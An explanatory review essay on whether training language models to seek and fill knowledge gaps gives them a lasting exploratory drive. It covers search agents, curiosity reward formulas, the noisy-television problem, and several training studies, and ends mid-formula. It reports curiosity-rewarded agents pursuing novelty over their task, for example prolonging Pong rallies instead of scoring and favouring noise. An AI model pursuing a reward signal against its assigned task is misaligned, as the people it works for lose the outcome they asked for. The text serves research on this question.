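# Do models trained to find and fill knowledge gaps develop exploratory drives that shape their goals?

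## What it means for a model to have an exploratory drive

An exploratory drive, also called a curiosity drive, is a lasting preference for learning, even when the information doesn't help with the task at hand. Psychologists have studied such preferences in people and animals for more than a century. Developers now train language models to do part of what a curious person does, which is to notice a knowledge gap (something the model does not know and could find out by searching, asking, testing or reasoning) and close it. That training may give a model only a useful skill, or it may also create a preference for finding things out. The model would carry that preference into long tasks where it works as an agent, using tools and reading the results over many steps. No known study traces one model from the training signal to such a preference and then to its effect on the model's goals. The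 existing evidence is fragmentary and comes mostly from research on other questions.

A search agent may keep investigating after it has its answer. In *SAAS*, Tang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained small language models to answer factual questions using a search engine over a copy of Wikipedia. They scored only how well the final answer matched the correct one. Within about 50 training steps, the model was searching on almost every question. The share of its searches made after it had already retrieved enough evidence kept rising, to nearly half. On seven standard question sets, 13% to 16% of the finished models' searches were redundant in this sense, but the models still searched on every question they could have answered from memory.

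The experiment gives no reason to think the model is curious, although a person who kept reading after finding the answer might well be. Training did not penalize searches, and one more search might raise the chance of a correct answer, which is how Tang and colleagues explain the result. Under those conditions, an agent whose only goal was a correct answer would also keep searching.

Agents can also stop exploring too early. *Search Discipline for Long-Horizon Research Agents* (2026) reports that, on long research tasks, an agent tended to settle on the first mechanism that looked defensible and write its report after one shallow pass. In one run, a control loop around the agent kept it from stopping because its best candidate scored within noise of the baseline. Someone who saw only the length of the record would see persistence in that run too, even though the control loop made the agent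 continue.

### Reward and goal

A language model's weights are numbers that determine how probable each next word or action is, given the text so far. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, a scoring rule gives the attempt a number (the reward), and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the steps in high-scoring attempts more probable and those in low-scoring attempts less probable. The algorithm that Tang and colleagues used compares several attempts at the same question. If the model searches and succeeds in six attempts at a hard question, but answers from memory and fails in two others, the algorithm makes searching more probable. If all eight attempts at an easy question succeed, some with a search and some without, their scores are equal, so the comparison doesn't make searching more or less probable. Rewarding only correct answers therefore increases searching on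 hard questions and hardly ever reduces it on easy ones.

The reward is a number used to compute the model's training updates. It usually exists only during training. The finished model can run without a scorer and may not represent the score internally, but training has changed how it is disposed to act. A goal, by contrast, is a property of the model itself. Saying that a model has a goal means that it steers toward some outcome in varied circumstances and changes its approach when the usual one fails.

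The reward in Tang and colleagues' experiment had no term for searching, but training on it made the model search by default. Several quite different models would have earned the same reward. One might aim at correct answers and search to find them. Another might simply have a habit of searching before it answers, and a third might seek new information and get the answers right as a by-product. If they search and score alike, the reward can't be used to tell them apart. So knowing whether a model was rewarded for closing knowledge gaps or for correct answers isn't enough to determine whether it aims to close those gaps. The same is true when developers add an intrinsic reward, which is a reward for novelty, surprise or learning itself. Researchers disagree about which of these dispositions training tends to produce.

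A model can also learn without any interest in learning. In *Natural curiosity*, a philosophical essay that draws on reinforcement learning, Nagel (2023) argues that a completely incurious artificial agent can gain knowledge while pursuing other rewards, because it corrects its predictions when events violate them, whether or not it was looking for those events. In some environments, such an agent performs optimally. A model's skill at finding things out is therefore weak evidence that it has an exploratory drive.

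### Curiosity as a response to a gap

*The psychology and neuroscience of curiosity* (Kidd and Hayden, 2015) reviews the work of the psychologist Daniel Berlyne, who in the 1950s and 1960s sorted curiosity along two dimensions. The first separates perceptual curiosity, which draws an animal to new sights and sounds and fades as they become familiar, from epistemic curiosity, which aims at knowledge and which Berlyne thought was mainly human. The second separates specific curiosity, a desire for one particular piece of information, from diversive curiosity, a general appetite for stimulation like the one boredom brings on. This second dimension applies fairly directly to artificial agents. An agent with something like specific curiosity would stay too long on a question it had already opened, while one with something like diversive curiosity would leave the task altogether.

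The phrase "information gap" comes from Loewenstein's *The psychology of curiosity* (1994), which describes curiosity as a "cognitively induced deprivation that arises from the perception of a gap in knowledge". A small amount of information increases curiosity and enough satisfies it, much as food does with hunger. The account fits an experiment by Kang and colleagues, which Kidd and Hayden also describe, in which people were least curious about trivia questions when they had no clue or were sure of the answer, and most curious when they had some idea but lacked confidence. Some paid to learn answers they could have had for free after the session.

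In *The Demand for, and Avoidance of, Information*, Golman, Loewenstein and colleagues (2021) define the gap more exactly, as a question that a person is aware of but uncertain how to answer. Most of what people do not know is not a gap in this sense, because it never comes to mind. Gap-filling training rewards a model for recognising that it does not know something and then finding it out. In Loewenstein's theory, a feeling of deprivation moves a person from noticing a gap to closing it. A model could recognise that it lacks a fact and look it up every time without having anything inside it that plays the role of deprivation.

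### Seeking information, using it, and wanting it

Information-seeking is behaviour such as searching, asking or testing, whatever the motive. An agent may seek information because it will help the agent get something else, in which case finding out is an instrumental goal. The agent has an exploratory drive only if it wants the information for its own sake, as a final goal. Scientific American's *How the Science of Curiosity Boosts Learning* gives the example of a child who asks why rainbows happen. She is probably curious if she has just seen one, but probably not if she asks the same question the day before a science exam.

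Kidd and Hayden doubt that an observer can reliably sort such cases. A monkey that distinguishes colours for the chance to look around its surroundings may expect to see something useful. Or natural selection may have favoured a general policy of seeking information because information is so often useful, which makes it hard to say whether the monkey's curiosity is genuine. Kidd and Hayden prefer to set the taxonomy aside and treat curiosity, roughly, as a drive for information from whatever source.

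The monkey's case has a close parallel in trained models. If looking things up usually helped across thousands of training tasks, a model could learn to do it by default, without estimating whether it would help each time. The distinction between seeking information as a means and seeking it for its own sake is hard to apply, but it matters for how a model's goals develop. An agent that gathers information as a means has a reason to stop once the information can no longer help, while one that wants information for its own sake lacks that reason and will accept some loss on the task to get more.

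Economists have a measure that makes the difference visible. The value of information is how much better an agent can expect to do at its task if it learns something before acting:

value of information = expected payoff of the best choice made after learning − expected payoff of the best choice made without learning

An agent must choose between two options. Option A gives a reward of 10 or 0 with equal chance, and option B gives 6 for certain. Without further information, A is worth 5 on average, so the agent should take B. If it can inspect A's hidden result before choosing, it will see 10 half the time and take A, and otherwise see 0 and take B. Its expected reward is then ½ × 10 + ½ × 6 = 8, so the inspection is worth 8 − 6 = 2.

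An agent that wants only the payoff will inspect at a price of 1, since 8 − 1 = 7 is more than 6, but not at a price of 3, since 8 − 3 = 5 is less. Suppose a curious agent also values the discovery itself at 2. Golman and colleagues use a model that adds up the motives for getting information, which are its instrumental value, curiosity, and how pleasant or unpleasant the news is to think about. If the news is neutral, the last term is zero, so the inspection is worth 2 + 2 = 4 to the curious agent, which will therefore pay 3.

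Now suppose the agent can no longer choose option A but can still inspect its hidden result. The agent will collect 6 from B whatever it sees, so the information has no value for the task.

| Option A | Price of inspecting | Agent that wants only the payoff | Agent that also values discovery at 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Available | 1 | Inspects | Inspects |
| Available | 3 | Declines | Inspects |
| Removed | 1 | Declines | Inspects |
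| Removed | 3 | Declines | Declines |

When A is available and the price is 1, the two agents behave identically. When A is removed, the payoff-only agent will pay nothing, while the curious agent will pay up to 2.

The example fixes the value of discovery at 2, but in people that value varies. Golman and colleagues gave 838 online workers a set of picture puzzles with a $2 bonus for solving the last three. The 475 who missed the final puzzle, and so had already lost the bonus, could see its solution if they clicked a button repeatedly, without knowing how many clicks it would take. Only 32 declined, and the average was 5 clicks. In one group, participants had usually solved the other two bonus puzzles and missed only the final one. Members of that group clicked 5.68 times on average, against 4.34 in a group where most had missed other bonus puzzles as well. The bonus still affected how much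 people would do for the answer, even though no one could win it anymore. If anything similar happens in a trained model, the model could work harder for information about an option that the experimenter has just removed than for information that never mattered.

### A test for the drive

The example suggests testing whether the model will give up reward for information that cannot help its task. Researchers have run essentially this test on animals. In experiments that Kidd and Hayden describe, monkeys chose between gambles with the same odds and the same amount of juice, but only one gave immediate news of the result. The juice arrived at the same moment either way, so the news could not improve any choice. The monkeys still preferred the gamble with the news and would give up juice to get it, valuing the information about a quarter as much as the reward itself.

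The words "cannot help" matter because a search for slightly useful information is weak evidence of motive. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) points out that how much searching is too much depends on the application. A casual conversation justifies little extra effort and a medical diagnosis justifies much more, while legal research demands such exhaustive coverage that the idea of over-searching barely applies. A model that runs a fifth search on a legal question may have judged the task correctly. The model must also have good grounds to know that the information is useless. Otherwise it may search because it expects a benefit, like the monkey that expects something from the view.

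To show what drives a model's searching, a test has to make the model give up some of whatever the task rewards when it searches. Tang and colleagues did this only as part of training, in a second stage that deducted a little reward for each unneeded search. The largest of their models then averaged 0.97 searches per question, against 2.94 for a counterpart trained on answers alone, while accuracy fell from 50.2% to 48.7%. This is good evidence that training can remove most of the searching, but little evidence of what had been driving it, because the deduction changed the model's weights. To find that out, an experimenter would have to deduct reward for searches by a model whose weights stay fixed.

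A test for an exploratory drive also needs more than one price. The curious agent in the example declines to pay 3 once option A is gone, so testing only that price would wrongly suggest that it has no drive. A single payment doesn't prove a drive either, because a model that inspects out of blind habit would also pay. A model with a preference for inspecting should stop paying when the price is high enough, and the preference should reappear in tasks that look quite unlike the training tasks. If it doesn't reappear there, there is little reason to call it lasting.

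In *Sampling Is Not Curiosity*, Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues (2026) reject behaviour as the criterion for curiosity. They point out that a language model's weights do not change while it is in use, so a new observation changes the text the model works from but not its predictive function. They call a system "curious" only if it predicts how its surroundings will respond to its actions, improves those predictions from what it observes, chooses actions for the improvement it expects, and keeps the improvement after its working context is gone. Their criterion can disagree with a behavioural test of whether a model spends resources on facts its task does not need. A model with fixed weights that reliably did this but retained none of the facts would pass the behavioural test and fail theirs. A system that ran the most informative experiments on an assigned material could meet their conditions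 without ever spending resources on a fact the assignment did not need. Their definition suits the question of how to build an artificial investigator, but the behavioural test is a more direct guide to whether a model will spend its time and tools on something other than its task.

The test concerns what a model does and leaves open whether it feels anything. Loewenstein's deprivation is an experience people can report, and a model being willing to give up something for useless facts would not show that it has a similar experience. Nagel follows common practice in attributing mental states to artificial agents, but adds that readers who think only living things can have such states may still treat the agents as useful models of them.

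## Rewarding new information: formulas and known failures

The most direct way to get an agent to seek information is to reward it for finding some. A developer writes a formula that scores each new observation, then trains the agent with an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm, using the score as the whole reward or adding it to the task reward. Researchers have built agents this way since 1990, mostly in games and small simulated worlds. Their experiments are good evidence about what an agent learns to seek under a given formula, but much weaker evidence about whether the agent would keep seeking it after the reward stopped.

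The main formulas reward surprisal, learning progress or information gain. They tend to favour similar behaviour in a deterministic environment but very different behaviour in a noisy one, where an agent can earn increasing reward even as its learning slows.

### Three ways to score an observation

All three formulas need a world model, the part of the system that predicts what the agent will observe next. Let s be the new observation and h the history of everything the agent observed and did before s, including the action that led to s. Then p(s | h) is the probability that the world model assigned to s in advance.

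Surprisal is how improbable the observation was:

surprisal = −log₂ p(s | h)

An observation to which the world model assigned probability ½ yields a reward of 1 bit, one assigned ⅛ yields 3 bits, and one assigned 1 yields nothing. The agent is therefore rewarded for observations its world model rated unlikely, whether or not the model improves afterwards.

Learning progress scores the same observation twice, before and after the world model has learned from it:

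learning progress = log₂ p_after(s | h) − log₂ p_before(s | h)

Here p_before(s | h) is the probability that the world model assigns to s before the update, and p_after(s | h) is the probability it assigns afterward. If the update raises the probability from ¼ to ½, the agent receives a reward of 1 bit. An observation that doesn't improve the world model's predictions produces no reward, however unlikely it was.

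Information gain needs a system that weighs several hypotheses about how its world works. Call a hypothesis θ. Its probability is p(θ | h) before the observation and p(θ | h, s) after it:

information gain = Σ p(θ | h, s) × log₂ [p(θ | h, s) / p(θ | h)]

The sum Σ runs over all the hypotheses. The result is zero if the observation leaves every probability unchanged, and it grows as the probabilities change. The agent is rewarded for changing its beliefs about how the world works. Elmoznino, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026), in *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?*, treat this as the ideal reward for exploration, because an agent that maximises it identifies the true hypothesis as fast as possible. This reward is also the hardest of the three to compute, because the system has to list every hypothesis it considers possible and update them all after each observation, which is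 usually infeasible in a complicated world.

### A hundred looks at a screen and a box

Suppose an agent can look 100 times at each of two objects. One is a screen that shows the result of a new coin flip at every look, and the agent knows the coin is fair. The other is a box that is red or blue with equal probability and never changes colour.

Each outcome of the coin flip has probability ½, so each look at the screen yields −log₂ ½ = 1 bit of surprisal. The agent's beliefs about the coin don't change, and its next prediction is still ½, so learning progress and information gain are zero. The first look at the box also yields 1 bit of surprisal, but it raises the agent's probability for the colour it sees from ½ to 1, so learning progress and information gain are 1 bit each. After that the agent knows the colour, and looking again yields no surprisal, learning progress or information gain.

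| Bits earned | Surprisal | Learning progress | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screen, each look | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Screen, all 100 looks | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Box, first look | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Box, each later look | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Box, all 100 looks | 1 | 1 | 1 |

An agent rewarded for surprisal has no reason to prefer either object on the first look. After that, only the screen keeps producing surprisal, because the agent already knows what is in the box. Even in a warehouse full of unopened boxes, the agent would get no more reward from opening one after another than from watching the screen, and it would get less if walking between boxes took time.

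Elmoznino and colleagues prove the general relation behind the example. If the world model updates its beliefs exactly as probability theory requires, then

expected surprisal = expected information gain + irreducible randomness

or, in symbols, H(s | h) = I(s; θ | h) + H(s | h, θ). The left side is the entropy of the next observation, which is just its average surprisal given the history. Now imagine that someone told the agent the true θ. Some of its uncertainty about the next observation would disappear. That part is I(s; θ | h), the mutual information between the observation and the hypothesis, and it equals the amount that the observation would, on average, reveal about θ. The rest is H(s | h, θ), which remains even for an agent that knows exactly how its world works. For the coin the sum is 0 + 1, and for the first look at the box it is 1 + 0.

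As an agent learns about its surroundings, it has less information left to gain, but the randomness remains. The predictable parts stop producing reward, and a growing share of its remaining surprisal reward comes from noise. Researchers call this the noisy-television problem, after a thought experiment in which a curious agent finds a television showing random pictures and never leaves it.

Surprisal can give too much reward even when the data isn't random. The digits of π follow from a short program, but a world model that can't discover the program predicts them no better than random digits, so each one continues to carry log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits of surprisal. Elmoznino and colleagues show that an imperfect world model adds another term to the equation, equal to its own prediction error, so surprisal also gives too much reward for any situation the model predicts badly.

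### From error to improvement

The earliest of these agents were rewarded for surprise. *Driven by Compression Progress* (2008), by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, describes his 1990 design, in which a neural network predicted an agent's next inputs and the agent's curiosity reward was proportional to the network's error. The design assumed that the network would improve wherever its error was high. If so, the agent would stop earning reward from a situation once the network had learned to predict it, become "bored", and move on to something the network couldn't yet predict.

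In *Curious Model-Building Control Systems* (1991), Schmidhuber described a problem with rewarding an agent for its network's prediction errors. Where the environment is partly random, the network keeps making errors, so the agent keeps collecting reward even though the network has no prospect of improving. His new system rewarded improvement instead. A second network estimated how reliable the first network's predictions were, and after each step both networks learned from the outcome. The agent then received the change in estimated reliability as its curiosity reward, along with any task reward. The same learning algorithm handled both rewards, so in principle a developer can make an agent curious with the same methods used to teach it anything else.

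Schmidhuber tried this in a two-dimensional world with 100 states, whose reactions were partly random and partly fixed. The world model's error on the fixed reactions fell up to ten times faster than under random exploration, because the agent soon concentrated on states where predictions could still improve. The world was very small, and because the baseline was random exploration rather than the 1990 reward, the experiment doesn't measure how much the change of formula contributed. A 1995 version used information gain itself, measured as the distance between the system's probabilities before and after an observation.

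*Driven by Compression Progress* uses the choice of a song to illustrate a reward for improvement. A listener who seeks learning progress will pick an unfamiliar song whose structure he can learn quickly. He will avoid a song he has just heard ten times, because he can predict all of it, and one so irregular that he can't find any pattern in it. Similarly, people in the trivia experiment by Kang and colleagues were most curious about questions they could half answer. An agent rewarded for surprisal would choose the irregular song, and would keep choosing it as long as it never found the pattern.

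### Fifty-four environments without a score

Researchers kept using surprisal despite the objection because it is simple and often works. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) tested it in 54 environments: 48 Atari games, Super Mario Bros., a two-player version of Pong, two simulated physics tasks and two versions of a three-dimensional maze. Except in a few side experiments, the agents had no other reward. The world model predicted a compressed description of the next screen from the current screen and the agent's action, and the reward was the squared error of that prediction. For a bell-curve prediction of fixed width, surprisal increases with squared error.

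The team used the game score only to measure how well the agents played, not to train them. They also removed the end-of-game signal, which can reveal a lot about the intended goal. In some games, an agent that gets +1 for every step it stays alive will reach a high score. Without the signal, dying was just another event, which sent the agent back to the start of the game.

The agents still learned a good deal. In the main comparison, they did better than random play in 75% of the Atari games when the description of the screen came from a network trained to work out which action the agent had taken, and in 70% when it came from a network with random, frozen weights. (An appendix gives about 71% and 67% for most of training.) In Breakout, where a ball knocks bricks out of a wall, the pattern of remaining bricks gets more complicated with every hit, so an agent rewarded for surprise gets more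 reward if it keeps hitting them. Losing the last life brings back the full wall, which the agent has seen many times and can easily predict, so it also gets more reward by staying alive. In a larger run in Super Mario Bros., an agent discovered 11 levels, found secret rooms and defeated bosses.

Beating random play is a weak test, and Burda and colleagues attribute some of the agents' success to game designers, who arrange games so that players who make progress keep seeing new things. When progress and novelty conflict, the agents pursue novelty. In Atlantis and Ice Hockey, some agents did worse than random play. In Pong, the agent learned to keep the ball bouncing instead of scoring points. When curious agents controlled both paddles, their rallies became so long that they broke the game software.

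The maze experiment tested the noisy-television problem directly. The maze had nine rooms, with the agent's start and its goal as far apart as possible and a reward of +1 for reaching the goal. Agents trained on that reward alone never reached the goal in any trial, so they had nothing to learn from. Agents that also received a surprisal reward typically learned to reach it every time. The team then put a television in the maze and gave the agents an extra action that switched it to a random channel. The television distracted the agents and slowed their learning drastically, even though reaching the goal still earned a reward. In long runs, they did sometimes come to reach the goal consistently.

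The extra action matters because one of the two ways of describing the screen had seemed to solve the noisy-television problem. A network trained to work out the agent's last action should keep only what the agent can affect, and so filter out a television that flickers on its own. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) calls the new action a "remote control" and, in its review of earlier methods, treats the maze result as proof that this solution fails once the agent can set off the noise itself. It also discusses a method that reliably avoided noisy televisions in small grid worlds but requires counting visits to each state, which isn't feasible when an environment has too many states.

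### What a frozen predictor can measure

Learning progress and information gain avoid the television in principle, but they are expensive. To measure learning progress in the usual way, the system has to retrain its world model after every observation and then test it again. Elmoznino and colleagues asked whether in-context learning could make this cheap. A sequence model, the type of network behind language models, can pick up a pattern from the data in its context without any change to its weights. If it predicts better with an observation in its context than without it, the difference might serve as a measure of what the observation taught. (Amayuelas and colleagues, whose definition of curiosity requires improvements to outlast the working context, would not count this as enough.)

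In this set-up, the sequence model first learns to predict what happens in many worlds under random actions. The researchers then freeze its weights and use its predictions to compute rewards for a separate agent, which learns to explore.

In most environments, what happens next depends partly on the current state and partly on chance. Their first result is that no formula built from a finite number of the sequence model's predictions equals information gain, on average, in every such environment.

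In a simple example, a light switches on or off at each step with a fixed probability θ. In one family of worlds, θ is always 0.25, and in another it is 0.1 in half of the worlds and 0.4 in the other half. A good world model predicts a 25% chance of a switch at the first step in both families, so a reward computed from that prediction alone must have the same average in both. But the first step gives about 0.09 bits of information about θ in the second family and none in the first, where θ is already known. Watching for longer would distinguish these two families, since two switches in a row are more common in the second. Elmoznino and colleagues prove that, for any finite number of steps, there are two other families for which every prediction up to that point is the same but the amount left to learn differs.

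The theorem rules out a formula that is exactly right everywhere, and leaves room for useful approximations. The team's own proposal pays for an observation according to how much it helps with everything that comes later:

look-ahead reward = Σ [log₂ p(s′ | history including s) − log₂ p(s′ | history with s hidden)]

The sum runs over all later observations s′ in the episode. On average, the reward equals the information gain plus one error minus another. The subtracted error is the information s gives about θ that the later observations don't reveal. The agent isn't rewarded for this information, because the reward measures only how much s helps predict those observations. This error shrinks toward zero as episodes get longer and the later observations reveal more. The added error remains however long the episode lasts. It arises because an observation also helps predict the next one when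 the next state depends on the current one, and the agent is rewarded for that too. For example, a robot that sees it is standing at a door can predict its next view better, but it has learned nothing general about the building.

This second error disappears when actions do not alter the state, so that each result depends only on the chosen action and the hidden rules of the world. Statisticians call this setting Bayesian experimental design, and the standard case is a series of independent measurements. The look-ahead reward then approaches information gain as the episode gets longer. Learning progress also becomes computable, because the system can calculate how likely the same result would be if the agent repeated the action. In general it can't be computed, because the system would have to use its later knowledge to predict s again from the earlier state, and a sequence model can only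 predict forward from the current state.

On average, the look-ahead reward is then lower than the information gain, and learning progress is higher. For example, if a coin's bias is completely unknown, seeing one head raises the predicted probability of heads from ½ to ⅔. The learning progress is log₂ (⅔ ÷ ½) ≈ 0.42 bits, but the information gain about the bias is only 0.28 bits. The excess shrinks as the agent learns the bias more precisely, but by then there is little information left to gain.

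Elmoznino and colleagues tested the rewards in three small worlds, all of the favourable kind. In the first, the agent could take 26 measurements to learn the shape of an unknown surface, which was divided into a checkerboard of 64 tiles. Measurements on half of the tiles had noise with a variance of 5, compared with a variance of 1 for the surface itself, and measurements on the other half had almost no noise. Agents trained on surprisal favoured the noisy tiles. Their reward rose during training while their knowledge of the surface fell, and they ended up knowing less about it than agents that measured at random. Agents trained on learning progress or the look-ahead reward did as well as agents rewarded directly for predicting the surface accurately.

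The second world was the code-breaking game Mastermind, in which the agent had eight guesses to find a code of seven pegs in six colours (279,936 possible codes). Without noise, surprisal worked about as well as the other rewards and came close to the best possible play. The researchers then made one colour in each game unreliable, so that any peg of that colour turned into a random one before the guess was scored. With this noise, surprisal did worse than random guessing, while the other two rewards still worked well. The results were similar in the third world, where the agent had five trials to work out how six potions transform 108 kinds of stone. Surprisal did well there until the researchers added noise, and then fell below random play.

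This is better evidence than the maze because only the noise differs between the two versions of each game. The result also explains why surprisal worked so well for Burda and colleagues, since most of what happens in their games is predictable. However, the worlds are tiny, and the sequence models were used in the same kind of world they had trained on. Elmoznino and colleagues warn that large models trained on broad data are often poorly calibrated, and that a predictor trained on random behaviour can fail in the unusual situations that a reward-seeking agent finds.

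How much of this carries over to language-model agents depends on whether their actions change what they observe later. Searching a fixed archive is close to the favourable case because one query doesn't change the results of the next, but editing code and running tests is not, because each edit changes later test results.

### Which curiosity, and how firmly installed

Information gain isn't the best reward for every purpose either. In *Merits of Curiosity*, Gruaz, Modirshanechi and colleagues (2025) simulated agents that each sought one of six intrinsic rewards in artificially generated environments. With few exceptions, agents that sought information gain discovered the most states and built the most accurate models. Those that sought novelty, meaning states they had rarely visited, spread their visits most evenly. This helps when the environment changes, because an agent rewarded only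 for information gain has no reason to recheck surroundings it has fully learned. Combining the two rewards came close to the best performance on all these measures, but the ranking of single rewards depended heavily on the environment. *From Curiosity to Competence* (2025) similarly reports that randomness and fatal dangers in grid worlds changed how well each exploration strategy worked.

So developers can deliberately train an agent to be curious, and the exact reward formula determines what it seeks. A developer who rewards surprisal, hoping for an agent that investigates, may get one that watches static. Researchers have since adapted such rewards to language models, where developers face the same choice of formula.

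It is less clear whether a curiosity reward leaves agents with a lasting drive to explore. Burda and colleagues trained agents on the first level of Super Mario Bros. and moved them to other levels, where much of what they had learned still helped. But the agents kept receiving the curiosity reward on the new levels, so the experiment tested whether their skills transferred, not whether they would keep exploring without the reward. The Mastermind agents provide better evidence of a lasting drive. They trained on many secret codes, and Elmoznino and colleagues set aside a tenth of the codes for evaluation. A trained agent chooses its guesses from the earlier guesses and replies, without seeing any reward, so it can keep collecting information in a game with a new code. That disposition is in the weights, but so far it has been shown only within one game, where gathering information was the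 whole point. None of these experiments removed the curiosity reward and then gave the agent a different task in which exploring put it at a disadvantage, so they can't show whether an agent trained on information gain has come to pursue it as a final goal.

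## How language models are trained to notice and fill gaps

A language model can learn to seek information without any reward for novelty or surprise. Tang and colleagues trained search agents that did so when only correct answers earned reward. Developers also reward models for deciding sensibly whether to search, for producing unusual text, or for posing themselves problems they can only sometimes solve. A model could earn some of these rewards, but not others, by learning something its task doesn't need.

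### Success that depends on finding out

For *Training a Generally Curious Agent*, Tajwar, Jiang and colleagues (2025) wrote ten groups of text-based tasks that a model can't complete reliably without uncovering hidden information. In twenty questions, the model identifies a secret topic by asking yes-or-no questions. In Wordle and Mastermind, it guesses a word or a code and learns how close it came, and in Minesweeper and Battleship, it searches a grid for hidden items. Other groups include a customer-service case, a murder mystery and a choice between slot machines with unknown payouts. A program or a second language model replies to the model's moves and questions.

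A small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, attempted most training tasks 20 times each. The team first trained it to imitate 17,181 successful attempts. For the second stage, they paired the attempt that succeeded in the fewest turns on each task with a randomly chosen one that had failed or taken substantially longer. They used 5,260 such pairs to make the actions in the better attempt more probable relative to those in the worse one. This update used the score only to determine which attempt to favour.

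The model's success rate, averaged over the ten groups, rose by 47% of its original value. To test transfer, Tajwar and colleagues trained on nine groups and tested on the tenth. When they left out the slot machines, where the model has 20 tries to work out which machine pays best, success on them rose from 42.25% to 62.25%, though that group's test set held only one problem. The gain on Mastermind was minimal when that group was left out. So some skill at gathering information carries over to unfamiliar games, but unevenly.

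Tajwar and colleagues wanted a model that gathers only the information a task requires, and they contrast this with intrinsic rewards for exploration. Their ranking of attempts discourages unnecessary questions. If one attempt at twenty questions succeeds after 8 questions and another needs 14 because six were irrelevant, training can favour the shorter attempt over the longer one, never the reverse. After training, the model also solved tasks in fewer turns on average, which suggests better questions more than a stronger drive to ask them. But a preference for information could have developed alongside the skill without hurting performance, because in these games a question that reveals a lot usually helps the model win.

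Sometimes the information pays off only on a later attempt. Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, trained for this case with meta-reinforcement learning, which means training across many varied tasks so that a model learns how to explore and adapt within each new one. Their model, Qwen3-4B, had up to three attempts at each task. After a failure it wrote a reflection on what had gone wrong, kept the reflection in its context and started again from the same position. An action earned credit for later success as well:

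return = reward in this attempt + 0.6 × reward in the next + 0.36 × reward in the one after

Suppose a model has two attempts at a puzzle, and the value of success on the second is multiplied by a discount of 0.6. The model can make up to two guesses, each with a 30% chance of success. Or it can use the first attempt to look around, with no chance of success, and then have a 90% chance on the second. Guessing is worth 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.426, and looking around is worth 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54. Ordinary training, which scores each attempt separately, would give an average of 0.3 for the first guess and nothing for looking around. Guessing also becomes the better choice if the developer lowers the discount below about 0.43. In the experiments, the best discount was about 0.6 in Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, and in Webshop, a simulated online shop, but 0.9 in Minesweeper.

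The table compares this training with the strongest ordinary reinforcement learning method that Jiang and colleagues tried. Both used the same number of attempts per update.

| Success rate | Ordinary, first attempt | Meta-RL, first attempt | Ordinary, within three | Meta-RL, within three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | 41.6% | 42.4% | 44.1% | 55.9% |
| Minesweeper | 52.0% | 44.1% | 55.1% | 74.4% |
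| Webshop | 73.4% | 67.8% | 75.2% | 89.1% |

In Minesweeper and Webshop, the meta-trained model did worse on its first attempt and much better by its third. It may have been trading some early success for information, which the return formula encourages, or it may have become less skilled at single attempts. Either way, a weaker first attempt made sense while more attempts remained. An experimenter could learn more by telling the model that it has only one attempt. If it still explored as much and its Minesweeper score stayed near 44%, the exploration would look like a habit that continues even when it no longer serves its purpose.

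The skill transferred to similar tasks. In ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, the team trained models on four kinds of chore and tested them on two others. Meta-trained models succeeded 81.0% of the time at cooling an object and putting it away, compared with 58.1% for models given ordinary training. For placing two objects, the success rates were 50.2% and 36.0%. Cooling is similar to heating, which was one of the training chores. Much of the benefit of extra attempts seems to come from the reflections. In Sokoban, a model that kept only the record of its earlier moves succeeded 34.8% of the time, while one that kept only its reflections reached 56.4%.

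### Deciding whether to search

In those games the model had to find something out. An assistant often has the answer already, or has no way to get it, so it also has to decide whether to search, ask the user, answer from memory or say that it doesn't know. A developer can train it to make that decision by assigning a penalty to each option.

Suppose a correct answer earns 1, "I don't know" earns 0, a wrong answer earns −1 and each search costs 0.1. A model that is right with probability p then expects p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 from answering. Here is what it can expect on three questions:

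| Chance of being right from memory | Chance after one search | Answer now | Search, then answer | Say "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 98% | **0.90** | 0.86 | 0 |
| 40% | 90% | −0.20 | **0.70** | 0 |
| 20% | 20% | −0.60 | −0.70 | **0** |

Searching helps slightly in the first row, but by less than the deduction for searching. In the third row it doesn't help at all, and the model does best to abstain. If wrong answers earned 0 instead of −1, even a wild guess would do at least as well as abstaining, and the model would have no reason to admit ignorance. The same calculation applies to asking a clarifying question, where the deduction represents the user's time. If a developer leaves out that deduction and trains with a simulated user who always replies, the model loses no points for asking, just as it lost none for searching in the first stage of Tang and colleagues' experiment.

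This reward comes closest to training a model to notice a gap and fill it, because the best policy depends on how likely the model's memory is to be right. A model might still do well using cruder cues, such as searching whenever a question names an obscure person. Tang and colleagues used the same principle when they deducted reward for unneeded searches. Training with such a reward directly discourages useless searches.

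An agent can also look things up at sensible moments without any such training. *Curiosity Driven Knowledge Retrieval for Mobile Agents* (Li, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for operating smartphone apps that uses a fixed rule to decide when to consult outside sources. Before each action, a model describes the screen it expects to see next, and afterwards it describes the screen that appeared. The system measures the difference between the word probabilities for the two descriptions and adds up these differences for each app. When the total passes a threshold, the system searches manuals, source code and records of earlier tasks, and condenses what it finds into a reference card for the agent.

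The cards raised success rates on a 116-task benchmark by an average of six percentage points across several models, and the system reached 88.8% with GPT-5. Li and colleagues call the running total a curiosity score, but no reward depends on it and the model's weights don't change. The agent looks things up because a programmer set a threshold, much as the control loop in *Search Discipline for Long-Horizon Research Agents* kept its agent working.

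### A bonus for unusual text

Reinforcement learning on maths problems often makes a model settle too early on a few ways of reasoning. Dai, Song and colleagues (2025), in *CDE* (short for Curiosity-Driven Exploration), tried to prevent this by rewarding the model for answers it would rarely write. For an answer of T tokens (words or pieces of words), the bonus is

B = −(1/T) × Σ log p(token | question and earlier tokens)

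The sum runs over the tokens in the answer. This is the surprisal formula from the previous section, averaged over the model's own words instead of applied to something it observed. It is also the logarithm of perplexity, a standard measure of how improbable a model finds a text. Left unchecked, the bonus would reward gibberish, so Dai and colleagues tie it to the reward r for a correct answer:

total reward = r + ω × min(|r| / κ, α × B)

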